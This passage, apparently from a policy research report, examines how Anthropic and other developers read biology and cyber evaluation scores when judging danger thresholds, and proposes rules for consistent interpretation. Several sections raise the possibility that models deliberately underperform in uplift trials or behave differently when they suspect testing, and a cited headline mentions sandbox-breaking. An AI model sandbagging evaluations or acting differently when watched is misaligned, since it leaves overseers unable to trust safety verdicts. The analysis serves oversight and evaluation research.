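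In 2026 developers turned to evidence about more skilled users. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports trials in which biologists with doctorates, not novices, worked with and without models. OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold in the GPT-6 Astra card measure what the model can do alone. This change follows from the thresholds. Once a developer applies the safeguards meant for models that could help novices, another null result with novices would matter mainly if the developer wanted to remove those safeguards.

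Neither laboratory trial included trained biologists, so both are weak evidence of how much a model could help an expert. A null result with novices may not apply to experts, because experts are more likely to notice a wrong DNA sequence and to know what to ask next. OpenAI's 2024 GPT-4 study hinted at this, as the experts' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students', though neither gain was statistically significant.

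## Anthropic's findings on novel biological weapons, 2025 to 2026

After Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it no longer had to show that its best models were of little use to novices, only that they fell short of the next threshold, which concerns skilled teams developing novel weapons. Anthropic called this threshold CBRN-4 until February 2026 and CB-2 afterward. It repeatedly concluded that its newest model was below the threshold, even as most of the automated tests supporting that conclusion stopped being informative.

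### Opus 4.5 and an uplift of 1.97

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its automated tests could still offer some reassurance. Anthropic used six computational tasks in pathogen analysis and engineering, and a score below a task's lower threshold could rule out the dangerous ability. Opus 4.5 exceeded that threshold on three tasks, the same three as earlier models. It also scored 73% on a test of basic genetic data processing, compared with 62% for experts with doctorates, so that test could no longer rule out a dangerous ability.

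The most important evidence was an uplift trial in which biologists with doctorates had four days to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic had registered in advance that an average score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of growing capability. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 66.8%, 1.97 times the control group's score, and 5.8 critical failures.

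These figures imply that the control group averaged about 34%. If one of the ten people with Opus 4.5 had scored ten percentage points higher, their group's average would have risen by one point and the uplift would have reached 2. A trial this small cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. Greenblatt objected that Anthropic seemed to rely mostly on this text-based trial, in which the model came extremely close to the threshold.

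Six months earlier, Anthropic had judged Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 "sufficiently close" to a limit of 2.8 and applied ASL-3. Opus 4.5 came much closer to its own threshold, but Anthropic did not apply the next level of safeguards. The 2.8 figure marked the limit of acceptable risk, while Anthropic described the new thresholds as "highly conservative" because even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. But Anthropic had also prepared the ASL-3 safeguards before it needed them, whereas in November it was still working out what the next level required.

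Anthropic admitted that the rule-out was "less clear" than it would like. It had little information about the state weapons programmes that the threshold described, partly because access to it is restricted. Its own red-teaming relied on one expert, who spent two days with the model. The expert found some of the model's ideas for enhanced threats credible, which had not happened with earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* calls the choice to stay at ASL-3 "a non-trivial decision".

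### Opus 4.6 and the end of the automated tests

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its automated tests for the higher threshold were "now largely saturated". Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower threshold on all six computational tasks. It passed the upper threshold on three of them, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses all the company's models. The model also outscored human experts on a test of difficult biological data analysis, by 61.5% to 57.3%.

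Anthropic said that saturation was "not indicative of harm" and meant only that it could no longer rule out some abilities that a dangerous model might need. This is nearly right, but by Bayes' rule the new results had to raise the probability of danger at least a little, because in November Anthropic had cited Opus 4.5's results on the six tasks as a reason not to apply stricter safeguards.

Anthropic now relied mainly on two uplift trials and a panel of more than a dozen experts. In the first trial, twenty molecular biologists with doctorates wrote reports on novel biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had said in advance that it would look for a significant difference and for at least some participants to succeed fully. It reported that the experts did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or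 likely to succeed.

The Risk Report is less reassuring about the same trial. It says that some plans concerned some of the experts, though none concerned all of them. A plan can be dangerous even if it doesn't alarm every grader. A model could therefore give a good deal of worrying help without meeting a standard of broad agreement, as it could under Google's phrase "consistently or completely".

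### Why did Opus 4.6 do worse?

The second trial repeated the virology task, and people using Opus 4.6 did worse than those who had used Opus 4.5. The table also includes the result for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Below 4.5, the line in 2025? | Below 1.8, the line since February 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 | No | No |
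| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 | Yes | No |

Anthropic suggests that the shorter trial may account for some of the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But in its later card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that all participants had 16 hours to do the work. The Opus 4.5 group could spread those hours over an extra day, which might have helped them.

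Chance is a simpler explanation. Each group had only ten people, and their results varied widely. The best protocol written with Opus 4.6, for example, had just two critical failures. If individual results typically differed from the average by two failures, a gap of at least one failure between the group averages would occur more than a quarter of the time, even if the models were equally helpful. The trial on novel workflows found no significant difference between the two models either.

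The low score may also reflect weak elicitation. The participants used an earlier version of Opus 4.6 with its safeguards removed, although Anthropic says this version's scores on automated tests were comparable to the released model's. In the Risk Report, Anthropic says that it deliberately removed some training data to reduce dangerous abilities, and that an attacker who obtained the model might restore those abilities by fine-tuning. In that case, the low score would describe the released model, but not necessarily what someone could do with a stolen copy.

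Opus 4.6 might also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. It matched or beat Opus 4.5 on most of the automated biology tests, so it probably hadn't lost its knowledge of biology. But this is as consistent with chance as with deliberate underperformance, and Anthropic mentions only the length of the trial in its published explanation.

Anthropic warned that "the margin for future rule-outs is narrowing" and did not use the drop to claim that the new model was safer. It was less careful in its record-keeping, restating Opus 4.5's average score as 61% instead of 66.8%, which would reduce the uplift from 1.97 to about 1.8 if the control group's score stayed the same. In the Risk Report, it also listed 5.6 critical failures for Opus 4.6, the figure its system card gives for Opus 4.5. Neither discrepancy changes whether a model crosses the threshold, but such errors matter when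 models come this close to it.

### A line that moved before it mattered

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the threshold for critical failures, so that a model had to bring the average below 1.8 instead of 4.5. The criterion of a twofold uplift no longer appeared. Anthropic said it made the change after further analysis and expert advice, and that the new threshold better represented the obstacles people meet when they take a protocol into a laboratory.

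The change did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, which was on the safe side of both thresholds, but it did affect the result for Mythos Preview two months later. Mythos Preview's 4.3 critical failures would have crossed the 2025 threshold and given Anthropic the "important signal" it had registered in advance. In the April card, Anthropic compared the result only with the new threshold.

A good argument for the new line is that a protocol is useful only if it has no critical failures, since any one of them makes the whole procedure fail. If each of the 18 failures were equally likely and independent, only about one protocol in 180 would have no critical failures at an average of 4.5, compared with about one in seven at an average of 1.8. The old line therefore gave warning long before complete protocols became common.

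But a rule-out test is meant to give early warning. If one biologist in seven can already write a complete protocol, the developer can no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic could have kept 4.5 as a threshold for closer investigation and added 1.8 as a sign of serious concern. However, it had said in November that it might revise the threshold, and it published the new one before the Mythos Preview result was public.

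### A test dropped after a high score

Anthropic's treatment of the six computational tasks comes closer to what critics allege. In November 2025 Anthropic said Opus 4.5 did not merit stricter safeguards, partly because it remained below the rule-out threshold on these tasks, although it had passed three of the six. In February 2026 Opus 4.6 passed all six. In April Anthropic left the tasks out of its card, citing "new concerns with task specifications and scorer implementations", and said they had played only a very limited role in earlier assessments.

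Anthropic therefore used the test to support a reassuring conclusion while scores were low, and announced its flaws only after a model had passed it. Anthropic also described the test's role as very limited, which is hard to reconcile with the November card, where it named the test alongside the uplift trial. Anthropic did not say whether the flaws raised or lowered scores. If they could lower scores, the earlier conclusion needs correcting too.

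The case still falls short of full proof. In February, Anthropic accepted the high scores at face value and stopped taking reassurance from the test. It did not use the test's flaws to restore that reassurance in April. Its fault was withdrawing the test without saying what this meant for its verdict on Opus 4.5.

### What the experts could show

Because most of the automated tests were gone, Anthropic relied mainly on human judgement to reach its verdict on Mythos Preview. It had more than a dozen experts work through attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 that it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 that it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

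Anthropic said it would see a meaningful sign of CB-2 ability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model a 4. The median rating was 2, only two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. The threshold made the experts' verdict easier to check than in the red-teaming for Opus 4.5, which had none. But it is a high threshold, because the model would have fallen short if every expert had given it a 3, even though a weapons team with a knowledgeable specialist always on call would surely benefit.

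Anthropic also repeated the virology trial and asked ten biologists with doctorates to plan a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help. It would have considered even one credible plan a notable sign if the model had contributed much to it and it stood out from earlier models' results. No participant produced such a plan. But if one in ten such biologists could succeed with the model, a group of ten would have no successes about a third of the time. The null results from the novice trials have the same weakness.

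In the virology trial, Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview without human participants. It averaged 4.0 critical failures alone, close to the 4.3 for people using it. The participants were therefore probably getting most of what the model would provide, though deliberate underperformance by the model would worsen both results.

One automated test was still relevant to CB-2. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that engineers gene therapies, had given an RNA design task to 57 human specialists since 2018. Mythos Preview's average score was better than those of three-quarters of the specialists on both parts of the task, which met Anthropic's first benchmark. It did not meet the second, which was to beat the best human. Anthropic called this ability necessary but insufficient for designing novel biological sequences, so the score could no longer provide much reassurance, but it did not determine the conclusion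 on CB-2.

Expert judgement is closer to the wording of the threshold than any of these scores, because the threshold concerns useful help. But outsiders cannot repeat it, and one of the experts cautioned that the model may seem most helpful in unfamiliar fields partly because people fail to notice its errors there. Anthropic also summarised the red-teamers' main conclusion in almost identical words for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, although it considered Mythos Preview significantly more capable. For Mythos Preview, it no longer listed two of the earlier weaknesses, flattery of the user and invented citations, so the experts may have seen progress that is not reflected in the main conclusion.

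thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, had already written that Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3 but that its process was "breaking down" and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5. Anthropic conceded much of this in April. It wrote that its most objective tests were saturated and that the remaining methods involved more fundamental uncertainty.

### A new policy and a new threshold

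Mythos Preview's system card was the first under Anthropic's February 2026 policy. Anthropic said it still had to state whether a model had crossed a threshold, but would put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on the overall risk after accounting for safeguards.

The overall risk is arguably more useful to know, but the change also moves the burden of proof. Under the earlier policy, doubt was a reason to apply the next safeguards. Under the new approach, Anthropic can find that a model has probably not crossed a threshold and report its doubts alongside that finding.

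Anthropic also changed the threshold. The table lists the main versions in shortened form and shows whether a model that gives well-resourced attackers significant help would meet each one.

| Version | What the model must be able to do | Would significant help be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 card, November 2025 | Raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one | Only if the help was very large |
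| Opus 4.6 card, February 2026 | Substantially uplift moderately resourced state programmes, for instance by speeding up existing work | Plausibly |
| Policy from February to May 2026 | Significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, towards weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Yes, if the help extends to such weapons |
| Text since the revision of 26 May 2026 | Replace the scarce specialists who now limit novel weapons, with damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No |

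In April, Anthropic acknowledged the problem with the third version. It wrote that, on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help because they made people more productive in general. Anthropic said it had meant a much larger change, such as continuous access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the text. It did so on 26 May.

There is some evidence that Anthropic did mean this. An older version of the policy referred to raising a team with the skills of entry-level biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme. Anthropic also argued that CB-2 would be meaningless if ordinary expert guidance, which is already necessary for CB-1, were enough to meet it. The new threshold also has a lower bar for damage, so it is easier to cross in that respect.

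Mythos Preview had crossed the old threshold if its text is read literally, but not on Anthropic's reading. Judging by the experts' ratings, the model had not crossed the threshold under the new text either. A developer is only loosely bound by its own wording if it can choose the intended reading in the same document that reports the results, even if that reading is sensible.

### Mythos 5 and safeguards without a crossing

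In June 2026 Anthropic judged that the next Mythos model, Claude Mythos 5, had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

That is very close to the wording Anthropic had replaced two weeks earlier. It also concerns people trying to cause harm, so it is more specific than a general gain in productivity. If the uplift extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19, Mythos 5 would have met the old threshold on any ordinary reading. Under the new one, it could provide significant uplift and still fall short because it could not replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic announced the revision before publishing this result, which counts against the suspicion that it rewrote the threshold to clear Mythos 5. Even so, the revision probably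 affected the model's status.

It had less effect on what the public could use. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Mythos to vetted organisations and as Fable, with stronger safeguards, to everyone else. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it was concerned about abilities with both beneficial and harmful uses. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the range of questions that Fable passed to the weaker Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, which proposes warning levels below the main thresholds, cites these restrictions as a case of a developer acting before a threshold is clearly crossed.

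In February, Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report that it had not extended its safeguards to every use that might contribute to novel weapons, because that could seriously hinder beneficial research. At the time, its case for low risk rested on the models' limited abilities. Once it was less sure of those limits, it blocked most biology uses and accepted that legitimate users would complain. That decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic explains away alarming evidence, regardless of how it labeled the model.

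The label still mattered because, in the same report, Anthropic recommended that developers of models past the novel-weapons threshold make them hard for even well-resourced attackers to steal or misuse. It thought this would probably require security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. It described its own security as sufficient against most attackers, but not against those with state backing. Blocking Fable's answers does not stop a state from stealing the model, and states are among the actors most able to develop novel weapons.

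*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the blocks by about 85% in August to limit false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

In September Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, which it now described as "functionally replacing rare expert talent". It held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version.

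An outside review published that month agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but criticised how Anthropic had reached its verdict. The reviewers found that most of the case depended on experts' assessments that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated confidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three evaluated the model's help with chemical weapons.

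A panel this small could easily miss a dangerous model. Suppose Anthropic still used its April benchmark, which required three top ratings, and a third of all qualified experts would give a model the top rating. A panel of nine would produce fewer than three top ratings more than a third of the time. The reviewers recommended recruiting more experts and developing new automated tests, because expert evaluations are slow and may not keep pace with new models.

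The reviewers also thought Anthropic might not have elicited the model's full ability in the RNA design task. Human specialists had two to three hours, while the model had up to two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers valued the specialists' time at $150 to $250 an hour and estimated that the specialists had two to ten times the model's resources.

An attacker's budget is the more relevant comparison for a safety verdict. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, which could easily spend far more than $50 on one design problem. The reviewers could not show that a larger budget would have raised the score. They asked Anthropic either to show how the score changed with more computing or to justify the limit.

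The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings, although it had given outsiders a similar version of the model to assess other risks. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic had at least listed red-teaming by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though not the detailed findings. The reviewers pointed to SecureBio's assessment of a recent Anthropic risk report as an example to follow, in which SecureBio could examine the unpublished evidence, ask questions and publish its own conclusion. Such a review would suit a verdict that depends on expert opinions about material too dangerous to publish.

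### Later models

Anthropic's models have continued to improve at biology since that review. For designing new proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, 82.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5, released in September, outscored the restricted Mythos 5.1, released earlier that month. The test does not measure the strategic judgement that Anthropic says its models lack, so these gains alone do not show that either newer model has crossed CB-2.

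Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the same division between a public model with strong biology safeguards and one for vetted organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, Fable 5.2 is blocking fewer harmless questions, which need not mean more risk.

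Both new models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic believes this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A disappointing result in an uplift trial is also harder to interpret than it was with Opus 4.6, because a model that suspects a test could hold back. Anthropic's verdicts on CB-2 now depend largely on what its models fail to do in front of experts, so it needs to rule out the possibility that a model held back before it treats such a failure as reassuring.

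## Rules for reading a score consistently

Developers could avoid the four faults by following six rules. Before running a test, they should state what each result would mean. They should reopen a verdict when a test behind it saturates, and apply any criticism of a test to its low scores as well as its high ones. They should also report how much effort they put into elicitation, decide in advance what to do if the evidence is inconclusive, and let outsiders review the interpretation as well as the score. Most of these rules come from published proposals, and developers in the cases above have followed some of them at times.

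### Stating the readings first

The STREAM standard calls for a developer to state what results would have changed its verdict. To be consistent, a developer also needs to write down how it would interpret a low, high, or intermediate score on each test. By Bayes' rule, a low score cannot be reassuring unless a high one is worrying, so writing down both interpretations exposes any test whose scores could reassure the developer but never worry it. Google's account of its multiple-choice biology tests would have failed this check.

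*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) rated 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on whether they quantify the results that would signal danger. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI stood out because its threshold for AI that improves itself includes a number, a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. No company quantified how well its safeguards must work.

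Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The ratings cover only the commitments in companies' frameworks, so Anthropic got no credit for the thresholds it published in its system cards. The raters work at SaferAI, which helped write G42's third-ranked framework.

A developer that states in advance how it will read a score spends little money but gives up some freedom to interpret a surprising result. It may also choose a bad reading. For example, Anthropic published an uplift threshold of 5 that probably no model could have reached. A rule written before the test will sometimes turn out to be wrong, and following it then would be foolish. In that case the developer can depart from the rule, provided it publishes the original reading beside the new one and explains what it has learned.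 It should be just as willing to do this when the original reading was the more convenient one.

### When a test saturates

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of background information to accompany every evaluation, either in a separate document or in the system card. One item is an obsolescence criterion, a condition under which the result no longer applies. Its examples include substantial further training and changes in how people use the model. Saturation could be another. For instance, a developer might say that it will stop treating a test's results as reassuring once one of its models scores within ten points of the experts.

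When a model meets that condition, the developer should ask whether the other evidence would be enough without the test. This reopens the verdict on the new model. The old model did score low, so its verdict needs another look only if the developer finds that the test was flawed or that weak elicitation kept the score down. Anthropic withdrew six computational tasks as flawed in April 2026 but did not revisit its verdict on Claude Opus 4.5, although that verdict had relied partly on them. SecureBio publishes corrections to its reports when it finds an error or changes its opinion, and developers could do the same for their verdicts.

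Replacing the test is slow, because a new benchmark or uplift trial can take months. Developers may also object that saturation is not itself a sign of harm, and that tests now saturate so often that no verdict would ever be final. But a developer can reopen a verdict without reversing it. If the other evidence is strong enough, the developer can say so in a paragraph, and otherwise the verdict depended on a test that no longer works.

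### The same criticism for high and low scores

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. A developer that couldn't justify its assumptions could draw no conclusion beyond the test itself. Developers would then find it awkward to cite a test as evidence of safety one year and call it a poor proxy the next, because they would already have defended it in writing.

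Developers and outside testers discuss assumptions less often than limitations. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and found that 18 acknowledged limitations, at least briefly, but only 12 acknowledged assumptions. A list of limitations does not prevent unequal treatment, since a developer can ignore the list when scores are low and cite it when they rise. It would help to note beside each limitation whether it raises scores, lowers them, or could do either, so that readers know which results it casts doubt on.

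Writing and reviewing these justifications takes a lot of expert time. Some would also show attackers which routes the testers consider most dangerous, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers should not publish those. A harder problem is that many of the assumptions are still so hard to justify that the rule, applied strictly, would stop developers from claiming safety based on almost any low score. Barnett and Thiergart would accept this, and would have regulators halt development where the justification is inadequate. A milder rule would let developers keep the weak evidence but give it little weight.

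### How hard the testers tried

Readers need to know how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the model could use in a test. Anterola and colleagues cite tests on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network, in which results improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Each tenfold increase brought roughly the same gain, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never completes the network at 100 million tokens might therefore complete it at a billion.

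A developer should report scores at two or more budgets, so that readers can see whether scores were still rising as the budget grew. It should also compare the largest budget with what a likely attacker could spend, and state which tools the model had and whether a version without safeguards was tested. SecureBio discloses this kind of detail in its own assessments and says when it had too little access to judge a model properly.

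The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. If it fails all ten, the rate could still be as high as 31%. Saying that a model "never succeeded" is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also says how many times the model tried.

More elicitation requires more computing, and no finite amount can prove that a bigger budget would make no difference. But developers can stop where likely attackers would have to. They can also publish how much money and time they spent and how many attempts they made, without revealing the prompts.

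### A default for undecided cases

When the tests are inconclusive, the developer still has to decide whether to apply the stronger safeguards. If it waits for the results before deciding, its commercial interest may influence the decision. It can instead commit beforehand, for example by promising to apply the safeguards whenever it cannot rule out the danger. Anthropic's policy worked roughly this way in 2025. The preamble to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also endorses the precautionary principle where poor or missing data prevent a complete assessment.

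A single default may be too simple for biology, because the highest thresholds describe a nearly complete ability to make a weapon. A developer needs evidence about the whole process to say that a model has crossed one, but needs to show weakness at only one step to say that it hasn't. Partial evidence therefore tends to lead to the verdict "not crossed", even if everyone involved is honest.

Proponents of intermediate warning levels would add triggers below the main threshold, based on things a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often they have to correct it. If a model reached a trigger, the developer would strengthen its safeguards unless it could justify not doing so.

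*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses a system of this kind. A model past a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, while a model past a "red line" requires a halt to its development or release. In 2025 the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested were past the yellow line for biology and chemistry. If most models set off a warning, the warning no longer distinguishes between them, and developers may come to treat it as routine.

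### Reviewing the reasoning

An outsider can confirm that a score is correct and still miss a bad inference from it. METR examined the inference when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report arguing that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Like verdicts on biology and cyber risk, that argument had to draw a conclusion about safety from limited evidence.

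Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which made the result look more reassuring. METR also criticised the survey's size and question wording, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it.

METR still agreed with the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it also had results from its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. The lack of such reports is reassuring only to the extent that they would have appeared if the model could do the work. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report it first received and one covering the changes it expected, so readers can see what the original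 got wrong.

SecureBio follows some rules of its own and a standard it developed with other evaluators. It chooses its methods, controls the interpretation of the results, and accepts no funding that depends on them. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot have unfavourable findings removed.

Experts seem to favour this kind of review. In the survey behind *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% of respondents, depending on the area of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would reduce risk effectively, and 98% thought them technically feasible. The survey did not measure what audits achieve in practice.

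Outside review also takes time just before a release, when developers are in a hurry, and may require access to dangerous or secret material. Reviewers often depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. SecureBio, for instance, asks some companies to cover its costs. But a reviewer usually has less at stake in the verdict than the developer, and disclosing the funding lets readers take it into account.

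### Putting numbers on the reasoning

Reviewers can check an inference more easily if the developer puts numbers on it. Anterola and colleagues propose comparing thresholds by the harm they would allow, using this formula for each type of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, and add up the differences across all types of attack. They then adjust the total for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, restricted access as less, and publishing the model itself can count as more. A developer using this formula would have to say how a high score changes the probability of success, and use the same term when it treats a low score as reassuring.

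For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a figure they take from American law, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

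These figures are illustrative, because Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, and the calculation leaves out how AI helps defenders. The $1 billion in the law also refers to a single incident, not a year's worth of small ones. Even if defenders stopped all the added common crime, though, about $18 billion would remain.

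The proposed cyber threshold does not depend on these dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it had completed The Last Ones from start to finish with fixed software and a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview would both have met this threshold in April 2026.

To guard against a fluke, Anterola and colleagues would also require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. This adds no protection, because one success in any number of runs raises the lower end above zero. One success proves that the model can complete the network, so the simple rule is defensible. But under that rule, more runs make a model with a low success rate more likely to cross the line, so the testers must fix the number of runs in advance.

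They give no such threshold for biology. They divide a biological attack into six stages and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 50% chance of getting the information right and a 1% chance of managing everything else. A model that supplied perfect information would double the overall chance of success, from 0.5% to 1%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people would try and how much harm each success would do.

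Nobody has the data to estimate those numbers, because there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Cyber researchers can at least use breach reports and simulated networks. Anterola and colleagues also found no biology test that covers the whole process, is widely accepted, and is not yet saturated. They conclude that a future threshold should depend on how much models help with the physical stages.

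*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) links test scores to attacks in more detail. It presents nine risk models, each of which divides a type of cyber attack into steps and estimates the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success, and the damage. It then examines how these estimates would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two cyber benchmarks. Nine human experts estimated the changes for one of the risk models, and language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale.

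In seven of the nine cases, the AI of the time increased the expected harm. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI that could reliably solve every task on both benchmarks. By these estimates, a perfect score indicates more danger than a middling one, even on a saturated test. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their human experts disagreed more as the tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the strongest models.

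### A worked example

In this fictional example, a developer wants to know whether a model gives novices dangerous help with biology. As in the earlier Bayesian example, the developer starts from a 20% probability of danger and will apply stronger safeguards unless the tests bring it below about 9%. Before testing, the developer publishes how each possible result would change the odds of danger.

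| Test | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice protocol questions | Below 50%: odds × 0.5 | 50% or more: odds × 1.2 |
| Open-answer troubleshooting | Below 20%: odds × 0.4 | 20% or more: odds × 1.5 |
| Small uplift trial with novices | Below 1.5 times the control score: odds × 0.7 | 1.5 times or more: odds × 4 |
| Expert red-teaming | Fewer than 3 of 12 experts report substantial help: odds × 0.8 | 3 or more: odds × 3 |

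A low result on either of the two question tests is stronger evidence than a high one, because both are rule-out evaluations. The reverse is true of the trial and the red-teaming, which could easily miss a real danger.

It then tests two models, one released a year after the other.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 35%, low | 88%, high |
| Open-answer troubleshooting | 12%, low | 45%, high |
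| Uplift trial | 1.1 times, low | 1.2 times, low |
| Expert red-teaming | 1 of 12, low | 2 of 12, low |
| Probability of danger | 3% | 20% |
| Verdict | Below the threshold; ordinary safeguards | Danger not ruled out; stronger safeguards |

A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. For the earlier model, 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 gives odds of 0.028, or a probability of about 3%. For the later model, 0.25 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 gives odds of 0.252, or about 20%.

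The later model outscores the experts on the question tests, and the developer might object that these tests are now too easy to be informative. It can then leave them out, but the other two results reduce the probability only to 12%, so the model still needs the safeguards. The developer could avoid the safeguards only by continuing to rely on the earlier model's low scores. To clear the later model honestly, the developer would need another test, still easier than the dangerous task, on which a low score would divide the odds by more than 2.5.

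The calculation treats the tests as independent, but a model that does badly on one set of biology questions will probably do badly on another. If the developer counted only the stronger of the two question tests, the earlier model's probability would be 5% instead of 3%, which is still below the threshold.

### Gaming, false alarms and ageing

Once a developer publishes how it will interpret scores, it has an incentive to train its models for the tests or to set thresholds that it expects them to stay below. SecureBio limits the first problem by keeping some tasks private and comparing scores on them with scores on the tasks it shares. It also forbids developers from training on its tests and gives them only summary results, so that they can't work on individual questions. These measures don't prevent a developer from choosing lenient thresholds, so outside reviewers have to check for that.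 But a developer that hasn't committed to an interpretation has less need to game the tests or thresholds, because it can choose the interpretation after seeing the score.

False alarms are a real drawback. The multipliers in the example imply how often dangerous and harmless models get low results, and therefore how often the verdict would be wrong. Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous. If the tests were independent, the developer would put stronger safeguards on about 500 of the 800 harmless models and miss about 17 of the dangerous ones.

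If each miss counts as ten false alarms, the total is about 670. Applying the safeguards to every model without testing would give 800, and never applying them would give 2,000. The tests therefore reduce the total by only about a sixth compared with applying the safeguards to every model. Reading the scores more leniently would not help, because more of the dangerous models would go without safeguards. The developer would do better to find more informative tests or make the safeguards less burdensome, as Anthropic did when it reduced the number of harmless biology questions that Fable 5 blocked.

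Fixed lines also become outdated quickly. By December 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved the harder Zero Energy network in every run it finished, so a line at the first completion of The Last Ones could no longer separate the leading models. Anterola and colleagues anticipated this and proposed a series of lines, with higher ones for finding unknown flaws without help and for breaking into hardened targets. A developer can also give its readings an expiry date and revise them before it tests the next model, since revising them after the scores arrive would defeat their purpose.

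### What the law requires

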